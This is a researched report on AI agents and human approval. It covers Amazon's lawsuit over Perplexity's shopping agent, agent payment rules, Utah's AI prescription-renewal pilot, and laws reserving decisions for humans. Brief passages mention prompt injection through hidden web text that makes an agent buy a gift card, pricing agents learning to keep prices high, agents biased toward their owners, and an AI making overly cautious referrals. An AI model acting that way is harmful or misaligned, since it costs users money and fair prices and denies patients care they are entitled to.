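Amazon says that it and Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause this kind of shopping and that Perplexity then broke the agreement, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant's requests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon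 tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025.

Amazon based its claims on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts without permission and disguising its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that only users had accessed Amazon's servers, and that everything the Assistant did there was at their direction. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Perplexity's appeal also accused Amazon of stifling competition to promote its own AI tools and show users more advertising.

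In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding that Amazon was likely to win but calling the matter a close question. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The user was the one accessing Amazon, with the Assistant's help, because only the browser exchanged data with Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never did so directly. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the law concerns access by a person, however advanced the tool. The judges were also wary because the same statute carries criminal penalties, and a ruling for Amazon might have exposed shoppers to prosecution for helping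 Perplexity get in. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" in these laws and to the way this Assistant works. It left open claims in contract and tort. An agent that runs on its developer's servers and connects to the store from there could fare worse in court, and WSGR Data Advisor advises developers to avoid such direct connections.

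Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues without the injunction. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on which computers communicated with which, so different technical evidence could still lead to a different result.

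Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, on the evening of 20 September, the day before filing the amended complaint. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that unauthorised agents breach the conditions of use that shoppers had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that passwords and payment methods are kept in secure storage, where Muse cannot see them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well.

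### Hold-up by the owner of the store

An agent that shops on Amazon needs an asset that Amazon owns. This dependence resembles hold-up, but Perplexity's case fits the usual definition poorly. Perplexity's Comet browser works on any website, so little of the investment in it is specific to Amazon, and Amazon had refused permission before Perplexity released Comet.

The definition fits the shopper better. After ten years, a customer has an order history, saved addresses and perhaps a paid membership, none of which will transfer to another store. Amazon's terms require the customer to keep completing the last steps of a purchase personally or to use an agent that Amazon accepts, though Amazon isn't using the customer's dependence to charge more. An outside AI that Amazon refuses can still recommend products Amazon sells, so the refusal limits it to giving advice.

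Nobody had settled beforehand whether an account holder may send software in their place, so in Grossman and Hart's terms the dispute is about who has the right to decide. The Ninth Circuit held that anti-hacking law probably does not give Amazon that right, at least for an agent built like Comet's. Amazon is now trying to get it from the contract with its customers. It can also block agents technically without winning a lawsuit, although an agent that looks like an ordinary browser is hard to stop. Some of its measures are only requests that agents can ignore. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* describes one, a change to the file that lists which pages automated visitors should avoid.

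Amazon argues in its defence that it should be free to choose its partners. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Shahidi and colleagues recognise a version of this argument. They note that an outside agent profits from product data that the platform paid to collect and keep accurate, and that the platform may invest less in the data if it cannot charge for it. They also note that restrictions on agents may be attempts to limit competition, and conclude that the terms of access need to be settled.

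Money also explains why the two sides may fail to agree on terms. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that the real issue was the tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue that Amazon could lose if people stopped looking at its pages. Suppose a shopper would pay $10 a month for an agent that can buy anywhere and $4 for one shut out of the largest store. Access to that store is worth the difference, $6 a month. If each such shopper costs the store $2 a month in lost advertising, any fee between $2 and $6 would leave both sides better off. If the loss is $8, no fee can cover it without exceeding what access is worth, so the store will block the agent even though its customers want it. Whether the block is wasteful overall depends on how much the advertising helped shoppers find what they wanted.

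### Permission to pay

An agent that a store admits still has to pay, and payment rules generally assume that a person approves each purchase. In the European Union, banks must confirm most online payments with two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a registered phone, and must tie the approval to a specific amount and payee. When a customer tells an agent to buy a tent if the price drops below €150, neither the exact amount nor the payee is known yet. Banks can skip these checks for small payments and for sellers the customer has marked as trusted. A seller can also collect later payments under a mandate the customer approved at the start. If the mandate did not state the exact amount and the charge is more than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer has eight weeks to ask for a refund.

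Newer schemes are designed for buyers who authorise an agent in advance. *Magentic Marketplace*, a 2025 paper on simulated markets of agents, mentions one from Google, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). In AP2, a buyer who is present signs a digital record of the exact basket and price, while one who will be absent signs a statement of intent that holds the agent to limits such as a maximum price and a deadline. A further record shows the bank or card network that an agent took part. Visa and Mastercard have developed tokens that replace the card number and can be used only by a particular agent. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* lists both companies among those forming partnerships for this kind of shopping.

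Under all of these schemes, buyers approve the instruction rather than the purchase. A spending limit protects them by capping the loss from any one mistake, but it doesn't ensure that the tent is any good. In Yan's coding experiment, rules that people wrote in advance did worse than approving each action, so buyers may also set limits that miss the errors they care about.

Who pays for a bad purchase depends largely on whether the buyer authorised it. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. If an agent stays within its user's limits but buys the wrong size of shoe, the purchase almost certainly counts as authorised, so the buyer has to rely on the right to return goods. For most online purchases in the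 EU, that right lasts 14 days.

Prompt injection falls between these cases. If hidden text on a web page leads an agent to buy a gift card for a stranger, the buyer authorized the agent to spend money, but not on that. The American definition refers to a person using the card, and how it applies to software is unsettled. A signed statement of intent would show whether the purchase was within the limits, but it would not make the agent's developer pay. Shahidi and colleagues describe the EU's new product liability rules as the most advanced attempt to deal with such systems. Those rules cover software, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for money spent on the wrong thing.

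### How much people use shopping agents

There is little good evidence on how much people use shopping agents. The newsletter AI for Ecommerce and Amazon Sellers, drawing on data from Adobe, puts agentic traffic at under 1 percent of visits to every major retailer. It reports that those visits are about 40 percent more likely to end in a purchase. These figures imply that agents account for at most about 1.4 percent of orders. The newsletter warns that people who already intend to buy may be more likely to use an assistant. The traffic figure could also be too low, because a retailer may record an agent that looks like an ordinary browser as a person.

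According to the newsletter, assistants have taken over the research that shoppers used to do on a store's pages. This fits the kettle example, where nearly all the time was saved before the payment.

Checkout inside chatbots has done less well. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from some sellers without leaving ChatGPT. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* describes it as "going through a makeover" and speculates that OpenAI could hand checkout over to Amazon as part of a wider partnership. This scenario assumes that the original version did not catch on. MIT IDE cites a forecast that shopping by agents will be worth $175 billion by 2030, which would require very fast growth. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, questions whether shoppers want agents at all.

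We can't tell from the low figures which friction matters most. Shoppers may not want to delegate payment, or they may be unable to because the largest store won't accept their agent. A store that opened fully to outside agents would provide better evidence than any survey.

### When everyone has an agent

Delegation can leave everyone worse off even if it helps each person who uses it. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. With AI, writing a tailored cover letter takes almost no effort, so employers receive far more of them and have more trouble finding the right candidate.

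Suppose that 100 people each apply by hand to their 5 favorite employers out of 20, and each employer receives 25 applications and reads them all. With agents, everyone applies to all 20. Each employer now gets 100 applications but still has time to read only 25. On average, each applicant still has 5 applications read, but by a random 5 employers rather than their favorites. Employers also can no longer infer from an application that someone really wants the job, because applying no longer takes much effort.

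Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas simulated a similar problem in *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, published in Strange Loop Canon. Customers looked for contractors, and each customer had hidden preferences over six attributes. A match formed when it was good enough for both sides. In a small market, AI helped by working out what customers wanted from a few paragraphs of free text better than a standard form did. Most of the gain came from reading the text, and little came from follow-up questions.

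Once every customer had an agent that could message contractors, requests rose fivefold, the share that got a reply fell from 48 percent to 2 percent, and net welfare (the value of the matches minus the costs of finding them) fell by 88 percent. Krishnan and Imas then introduced prices, so that agents could show how much a match was worth to them, and this restored most of the lost welfare. A market with 1,000 customers and 1,000 contractors has a million possible pairs, but each participant can respond to a price without contacting all the others.

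The size of the collapse depends on how the simulation treats overloaded contractors. They answered only about a fifth as many messages as before, and the reply rate fell to 2 percent. If they had kept answering as many, it would have fallen to about 10 percent. A real contractor with a good AI might cope much better. The direction of the effect is more believable than the 88 percent figure, because people sending messages that take almost no effort to send ignore the time others spend dealing with them.

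Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge automated visitors for each page they collect. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social media sites might charge for posting. A fee that a serious applicant could afford could still stop an agent from sending thousands of applications, though it would be hardest on people with little money.

### Steering and inattentive buyers

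An agent's owner may also use it to influence what people buy. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that an agent that only recommends products can affect prices by choosing which ones a person sees. If the agent also makes the purchase, any consistent bias in its choices changes the demand that sellers face. They note that such a bias can even help consumers, because sellers set prices in response to it. For instance, an agent that refuses to pay more than a certain amount may push prices down.

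The bias may also favour whoever pays for the agent. Shahidi and colleagues expect that many agents will be free and supported by advertising, or bundled with phones or delivery services. Shoppers can protect themselves by checking the agent's purchases, but this takes time. If repeating a search takes 15 minutes and a shopper values their time at $20 an hour, checking a purchase is worthwhile only if they expect to have lost more than $5 on it. An agent could therefore take almost $5 on each of 100 purchases a year, and checking them all still wouldn't be worthwhile. Checking 5 at random would take only 75 minutes, worth $25, and might reveal the pattern. Spot checks are more useful when the shopper can replace the agent than when it is built into the store's search bar.

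Some sellers now profit from customers who do not pay attention. For example, many people choose phone contracts that do not suit their usage, and companies earn more as a result. Shahidi and colleagues argue that an agent that reads the whole contract and knows the customer's usage would make such pricing less profitable. The agent would also be harder to influence with a countdown clock or an uninformative advertisement. If agents consistently sent buyers to better products, sellers would have more reason to improve their products and less reason to spend on persuasion.

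The internet also made comparison easy, but it mostly didn't eliminate price differences for the same goods, contrary to what many economists expected. Sellers made their prices harder to compare, and when products differ, better search can even raise prices by leading each buyer to the version they like most. Sellers are already adapting their pages to influence language models. Hadfield and Koh also point to experiments in which independent pricing agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level.

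Unlike a person using a price comparison site, a shopping agent does not tire of reading the small print. Sellers could make the small print longer, but that would not deter an agent as it deters a person. Agents are most useful when they can compare stores. A store has little reason to provide an agent that shows customers the same product at a lower price elsewhere, so much of the benefit depends on whether stores must admit agents they do not control.

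## Prescription renewals and the doctor's signature

Amazon can refuse a shopping agent because it owns the store. For prescriptions, the barrier is legal, since state laws generally reserve prescribing for licensed people. Renewals are a useful test of this barrier because each one takes a doctor only a few minutes and an AI can do most of the preparation.

### From the empty bottle to the signature

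Suppose a patient has taken lisinopril, a blood pressure tablet, for two years and has used the last refill on the prescription. The patient or the pharmacist contacts the doctor's practice, where staff add the request to a queue. A doctor, often one covering for the patient's own, approves it, and the pharmacy can dispense again. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes these queues as involving little individual review of recent test results, though it notes that precise national data are scarce.

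The wait is much longer for a patient without a regular doctor. The office cites an estimate that 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a first appointment can take weeks or months. A Utah pharmacist may already dispense 30 days' supply, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation if the drug is not a controlled substance and the patient's prescription is on file.

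The office quotes estimates that link missed doses to about 125,000 American deaths a year, but paperwork causes only some missed doses. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Matt Pavelle, co-founder of the AI company Doctronic, attributes about 30 percent of them to "friction in the system." His figure includes people who cannot afford the medicine, and faster renewals won't help them.

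### The Doctronic agreement

Doctronic began with advice. Its AI discusses symptoms with patients for free, and anyone who needs a doctor can pay $39 for a video visit. In October 2025 the company signed a contract with Utah, published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), that lets the AI renew a resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The permission lasts 12 months and does not extend to starting a new drug or changing a treatment plan. The news site techdatorom gives the price as $4 a renewal.

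The patient first proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the old label or bottle. The AI checks the photo against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due. If everything fits the guidelines, the renewal goes to the pharmacy marked as coming from an AI.

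The AI must refer the case to a Utah-licensed doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, if the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines, or if the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point.

The original list has 192 drugs and excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The count overstates the list's scope because some of the products, such as vitamin E and melatonin, are sold without a prescription. But the list also includes antidepressants and blood thinners. According to the office's memorandum, it leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet metformin and levothyroxine are on it, and the same memorandum gives kidney and thyroid tests as examples of results that can matter to a renewal.

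Doctors are supposed to review renewals in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each decision before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks each one afterwards. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, described a stricter first phase to IT Brief UK, with 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare describes a looser second phase, with a sample of 10 percent of cases. The agreement allows the office to amend the protocol in writing.

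For its part, the state has promised that its licensing division will not pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice over these renewals. The division also will not discipline the "named prescriber", a doctor whose name appears on the renewal but who has no contact with the patient. A renewal can therefore still carry a doctor's signature when the doctor no longer makes the decision.

### Five months of results

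When the pilot became public, Fortune (2026) reported that an AI was prescribing with "no doctor required". According to Fierce Healthcare, the programme was still in its first phase seven months in, and doctors were approving every renewal. Up to that point the AI had only given advice, and to doctors rather than patients.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. For the other 9 percent, the doctor asked for more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. Counting approval by either doctor as agreement raises the rate to 97 percent. This measure could only raise the rate, because the second doctor saw only cases the first had questioned.

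The AI referred the remaining 28 percent of cases instead of renewing them. Doctors agreed with 69 percent of these decisions and called the rest overly cautious. So out of every 100 requests, doctors questioned six or seven renewals and thought about nine referrals were unnecessary. Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would save doctors' time but might let more doubtful renewals through.

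The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since begun an independent review. About three months after launch, the state's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases.

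A second pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews some psychiatric drugs, has a clearer pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with the AI on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement rates of 91 and 97 percent would both fail. But in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, officials reported that doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. If that holds for psychiatric drugs, a human doctor could fail Legion's test. Agreement rates partly measure how much doctors differ, so they are a poor substitute for counting patients who came to harm.

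### Objections and revisions

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued mainly that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without one can spend years on outdated treatment.

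State officials refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was still reviewing every case and reminded the board that its role was advisory. The American College of Physicians, which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and related specialists, wrote to the board asking it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. A pharmacist objected in *Drug Topics* (2026) that the AI, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril.

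The board and the state disagreed partly because the board described what a good renewal involves, while the state compared the AI with how renewals often happen. Both accounts can be right, but the office conceded that its comparison with emergency rooms and pharmacists was incomplete, because those professionals see the patient. It also conceded that a full medical record matters most in long-term illness, which is the pilot's whole subject.

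In May the office considered making access to that record compulsory. It instead recommended requiring Doctronic to offer to retrieve the record or arrange a free telehealth visit, and to note the reason if the patient declines both. It argued that compulsory access would exclude many of the people without a regular doctor whom the pilot was meant to help.

It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding conditions for several others. Before renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban, for example, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and send any worrying answer to a doctor. The patient would also need current blood tests and a doctor's visit at around day 90. The later slides list the removal of one drug, clearer procedures for others, stronger record requirements, and outside validation of the company's data.

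### One renewal under three rules

The table compares three rules for a single request. The figures are assumptions, except for the 28 percent of cases referred, which comes from Doctronic's results. A doctor's time costs $3 a minute, and a full decision takes 4 minutes. Staff work costs $3 a request, and the AI's interview and identity check cost $1. Under the batch rule, a doctor spends 30 seconds on each renewal the AI recommends. Under the audit rule, a doctor later reviews a tenth of these renewals, spending 4 minutes on each. Waiting, including the risk of running out of medication, costs the patient an average of $2 in the ordinary queue and 50 cents in a daily batch.

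| Cost per request | Doctor performs it | Doctor approves a batch | AI acts, doctor audits later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff work or AI | $3.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Doctor's full decisions | $12.00 | $3.36 | $3.36 |
| Batch approval or audit | – | $1.08 | $0.86 |
| Patient's wait | $2.00 | $0.92 | $0.56 |
| Total, before mistakes | $17.00 | $6.36 | $5.78 |

About 95 percent of the saving comes from letting the AI gather the information and prepare the decision. Removing the doctor's approval as well saves only another 58 cents per request. If a serious mistake costs $50,000, batch approval pays for itself by preventing one such mistake in about 87,000 requests. That is a very low rate, but a doctor approving in batches handles 120 renewals an hour, and the coding prompts showed how quickly attention can fade.

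The AI is cheaper than having a doctor do all the work unless it makes at least one extra $50,000 mistake in about 4,500 requests. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below this, reviewers would need to check about 13,400 renewals and find no such mistake. Doctronic's first two phases cover 1,250 patients. If doctors now spend only one minute on a renewal, as the office's account of the queues suggests some might, the saving falls by more than half, and a lower rate of mistakes would cancel it.

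### Where federal law separates advice from action

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software intended to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline. Its recommendations must go to a health professional, and it must be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each one, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

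An AI that interviews the lisinopril patient, recommends renewal to a doctor and shows its reasons could meet these conditions. If the AI instead sends the renewal directly to the pharmacy, no professional receives a recommendation or reviews its basis, and the exemption no longer applies. The supplier would then face device regulation as well as the state's rules on who may prescribe.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on advisory software. Under the 2022 guidance, software that offered one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally did not qualify for the exemption. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This could cover a recommendation such as "Renew this prescription."

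Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to keep their AI advisory. On the assumptions in the table, a company that prepares renewals for a doctor to approve gets nearly all of the saving without needing permission for its AI to prescribe. The exemption depends on whether the software is intended to make independent review possible, and doesn't require proof that the doctor carried out that review. A supplier can stay within the exemption even if busy doctors approve almost everything, so the rule does more to keep a doctor in the process than to ensure careful review.

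A separate federal rule says that a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced in January 2025, would let an AI count as such a practitioner if the state involved passed a law authorising it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the AI. A state could therefore refuse by not passing such a law. The bill had not changed this by July 2026, when the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws technically did not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. But Utah had waived its own requirements, and the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

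Some other states have instead passed laws to reserve professional licences for humans, according to the law firm Quarles' analysis, *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from implying that a licensed person is providing the care.

### What the signature buys

The doctor who signs a renewal may remember that the patient fainted last month, or see a kidney test that Surescripts does not hold. Without the doctor, the AI could get the test from the patient's record and a blood pressure reading from a pharmacist or a home monitor. Regular visits would catch some of what nobody thought to ask about. These substitutes cost money and add back some of the hand-offs that the AI removes, but they may provide more knowledge than a covering doctor who has never met the patient and spends 30 seconds on the request.

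The doctor's signature also identifies who will answer for the decision. Doctronic has arranged malpractice insurance that, according to IT Brief UK, explicitly covers the AI and gives it the same legal responsibility as a prescribing doctor. "We will take the risk," Oskowitz said. But its terms of service included a statement that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200.

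The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for the pilot's renewals, and the state's slides list updated terms among the changes. The agreement leaves injured patients free to seek any legal remedy from Doctronic. Insurance makes that right more valuable, since a young company might otherwise be unable to pay. Covering claims is also a real cost at this price, since one successful $50,000 claim in every 25,000 renewals would use up $2 of each $4 fee.

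Courts have not settled who is liable when an AI prescribes. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that this was mostly because nobody had asked them to. Insurance also can't replace professional discipline, which can take away a careless doctor's licence and livelihood. The state can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, but while that would hurt the company, it might not affect the people who built the system.

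Requiring a doctor's signature also limits volume, an effect that gets less attention. A doctor who spends 4 minutes on each renewal can approve 15 an hour, so one doctor's bad habit reaches a limited number of patients. An AI can repeat the same mistake across a whole state in a day. If auditors check a random 10 percent of renewals and always recognise the mistake, the AI will make it 22 times before they have a 90 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If they check 5 percent, it will make it 45 times. Phased growth, daily caps and an automatic stop after certain complaints could limit volume more deliberately than a shortage of doctors does, although a cap would also limit the benefit to people who can't get an appointment.

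### Why a licence holds and how an exemption loosens it

Unlike users and suppliers of coding agents, who could agree to drop the approval prompt, a patient and an AI company cannot agree to skip the doctor's signature, however much both would gain. Practising without a licence is illegal, and pharmacists, who risk their own licences, check the prescription before handing over the drug. Competition cannot easily weaken a requirement that outsiders have a duty to enforce. Doctors also have an interest in defending it. Their reasons may concern safety, income or both, and economists who study licensing have long struggled to separate the two.

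Utah loosened the requirement without repealing it. A 2024 law created the office and allowed it to adjust existing rules for one AI product at a time, for a limited period. The office can do this only if the agency that regulates the profession consents. For Doctronic that agency was the licensing division, and the medical board had no veto. Zach Boyd, the office's director, told Fierce Healthcare that applicants usually argue that legislators never meant to block their kind of technology. This argument is plausible for laws written when only people could prescribe, but it leaves officials to judge what legislators would have wanted.

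The exemption is narrow. It covers one company and a fixed list of drugs, leaves federal law in force, and expires after 12 months unless the state grants a single extension of up to another 12. Its wider effect comes from Utah approving more pilots like it. In October 2026 the state added three, for first acne prescriptions, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that these could eventually provide medication and care plans without human review. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the acne service, from Nolla Health, starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of review by doctors.

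Six months earlier, the state had reassured its medical board that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions. That is still true of Doctronic. Mello had warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which agreeing to one use of AI soon leads to a much larger role than anyone first imagined. The slides mention about 40 more proposals and some ideas for permanent rules. One of these rules would give an AI something like a doctor's licence after an FDA evaluation and a supervised "digital residency".

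## Decisions the law reserves for a human

Medical licensing limits who may prescribe, whatever tools they use. Newer laws let software recommend a decision, but a person must make it or at least be able to overrule the software. Many of these decisions are refusals, such as an insurer declining to pay for treatment or a bank turning down a loan. A company that wrongly refuses a claim saves money while someone else bears the loss, unlike a developer who approves a bad command and may lose their own files. The company therefore has little reason of its own to pay for careful checking.

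### Health coverage in California

American health plans often refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. California already allowed only doctors and other licensed professionals to make such refusals. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, extended the rule by barring software from making these decisions. About a quarter of health insurance claims in the state had been denied the year before, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). The bill's author, Josh Becker, said in a California Senate statement that AI should not have "the final say" on a patient's care.

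Under SB 1120, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must make those decisions by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The ban covers only decisions against the patient, so a plan can probably let software approve requests, although one sentence in the law reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a professional. If approvals can be automatic, a plan saves a professional's time by approving a request instead of refusing it, so it has a small reason to approve cheap requests.

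To show compliance, a plan files its written procedures with the regulator, including how it uses and oversees the software. It must periodically review the software's performance and make the software available for inspection. When it refuses a request, it must give the treating doctor the responsible professional's name and direct telephone number, and tell the patient how to file a grievance. The regulator checks compliance during its regular surveys of each plan and can penalize each failure, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime.

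None of this shows whether the professional read the file. The law gives a plan at most five business days for most decisions and 72 hours for urgent ones, but sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many refusals one doctor may sign in a day. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), guidance for the insurers it supervises, repeats the main duties but adds neither requirement.

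### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the American insurer Cigna rejected some claims. A system called PxDx checked whether the diagnosis on each bill was one for which Cigna would cover the procedure. If it wasn't, the system sent the claim to a company doctor, who could reject a whole batch at once without opening any patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

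Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple code-matching rather than AI, that it covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. The last point is fair, though patients may still have to pay the bill if Cigna denies their claim. But if matching the codes was enough to decide a claim, a doctor's click served no medical purpose, although it did provide the doctor's decision that state laws and the plans' own terms required.

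Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge let part of the case go ahead, including an argument that Cigna had not followed plans under which a medical director decides what is medically necessary. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how carefully the doctors worked.

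A plan could not avoid SB 1120 by arguing that PxDx isn't AI, because the law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool." It also applies to reviews after treatment. A 1.2-second approval could hardly count as reviewing and considering a patient's history. To prove a violation, though, the regulator would need records of how long each decision took, and the law does not expressly require plans to keep them.

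### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

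The leading case on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it told her the score and outlined its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

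The court rejected that defence. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted in the National Law Review). A low score led the lender to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court feared that companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by splitting the work. The German court that referred the case had explained that the lender could not tell OQ how the score worked because it did not know, and SCHUFA would not have to tell her because it had not made the decision.

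An adviser can therefore become the decision-maker in law because of how its customers behave. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the credit agency, and not only the lender, must now comply with Article 22. This rule is stricter than the American exemption for medical software, which depends on whether the supplier intended a professional to be able to review each recommendation. A supplier in SCHUFA's position has to care whether its customers actually review its recommendations.

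Article 22 does not define how much a person must do for a decision to stop being "solely" automated. Joint guidance from Europe's data protection authorities requires meaningful oversight, not just a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. The company must be able to show that it complies. If it breaches Article 22, a regulator can fine it up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and people can claim compensation for harm. Enforcement can be slow. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, but the Court of Justice did not rule until December 2023, and it left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception for SCHUFA.

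The rule may change. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected to a European Commission proposal that it said would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states later dropped that proposal, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until those negotiations end, the existing text applies.

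### Oversight as a design requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This is a weaker requirement than having a human in the loop, which is how people often describe it. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

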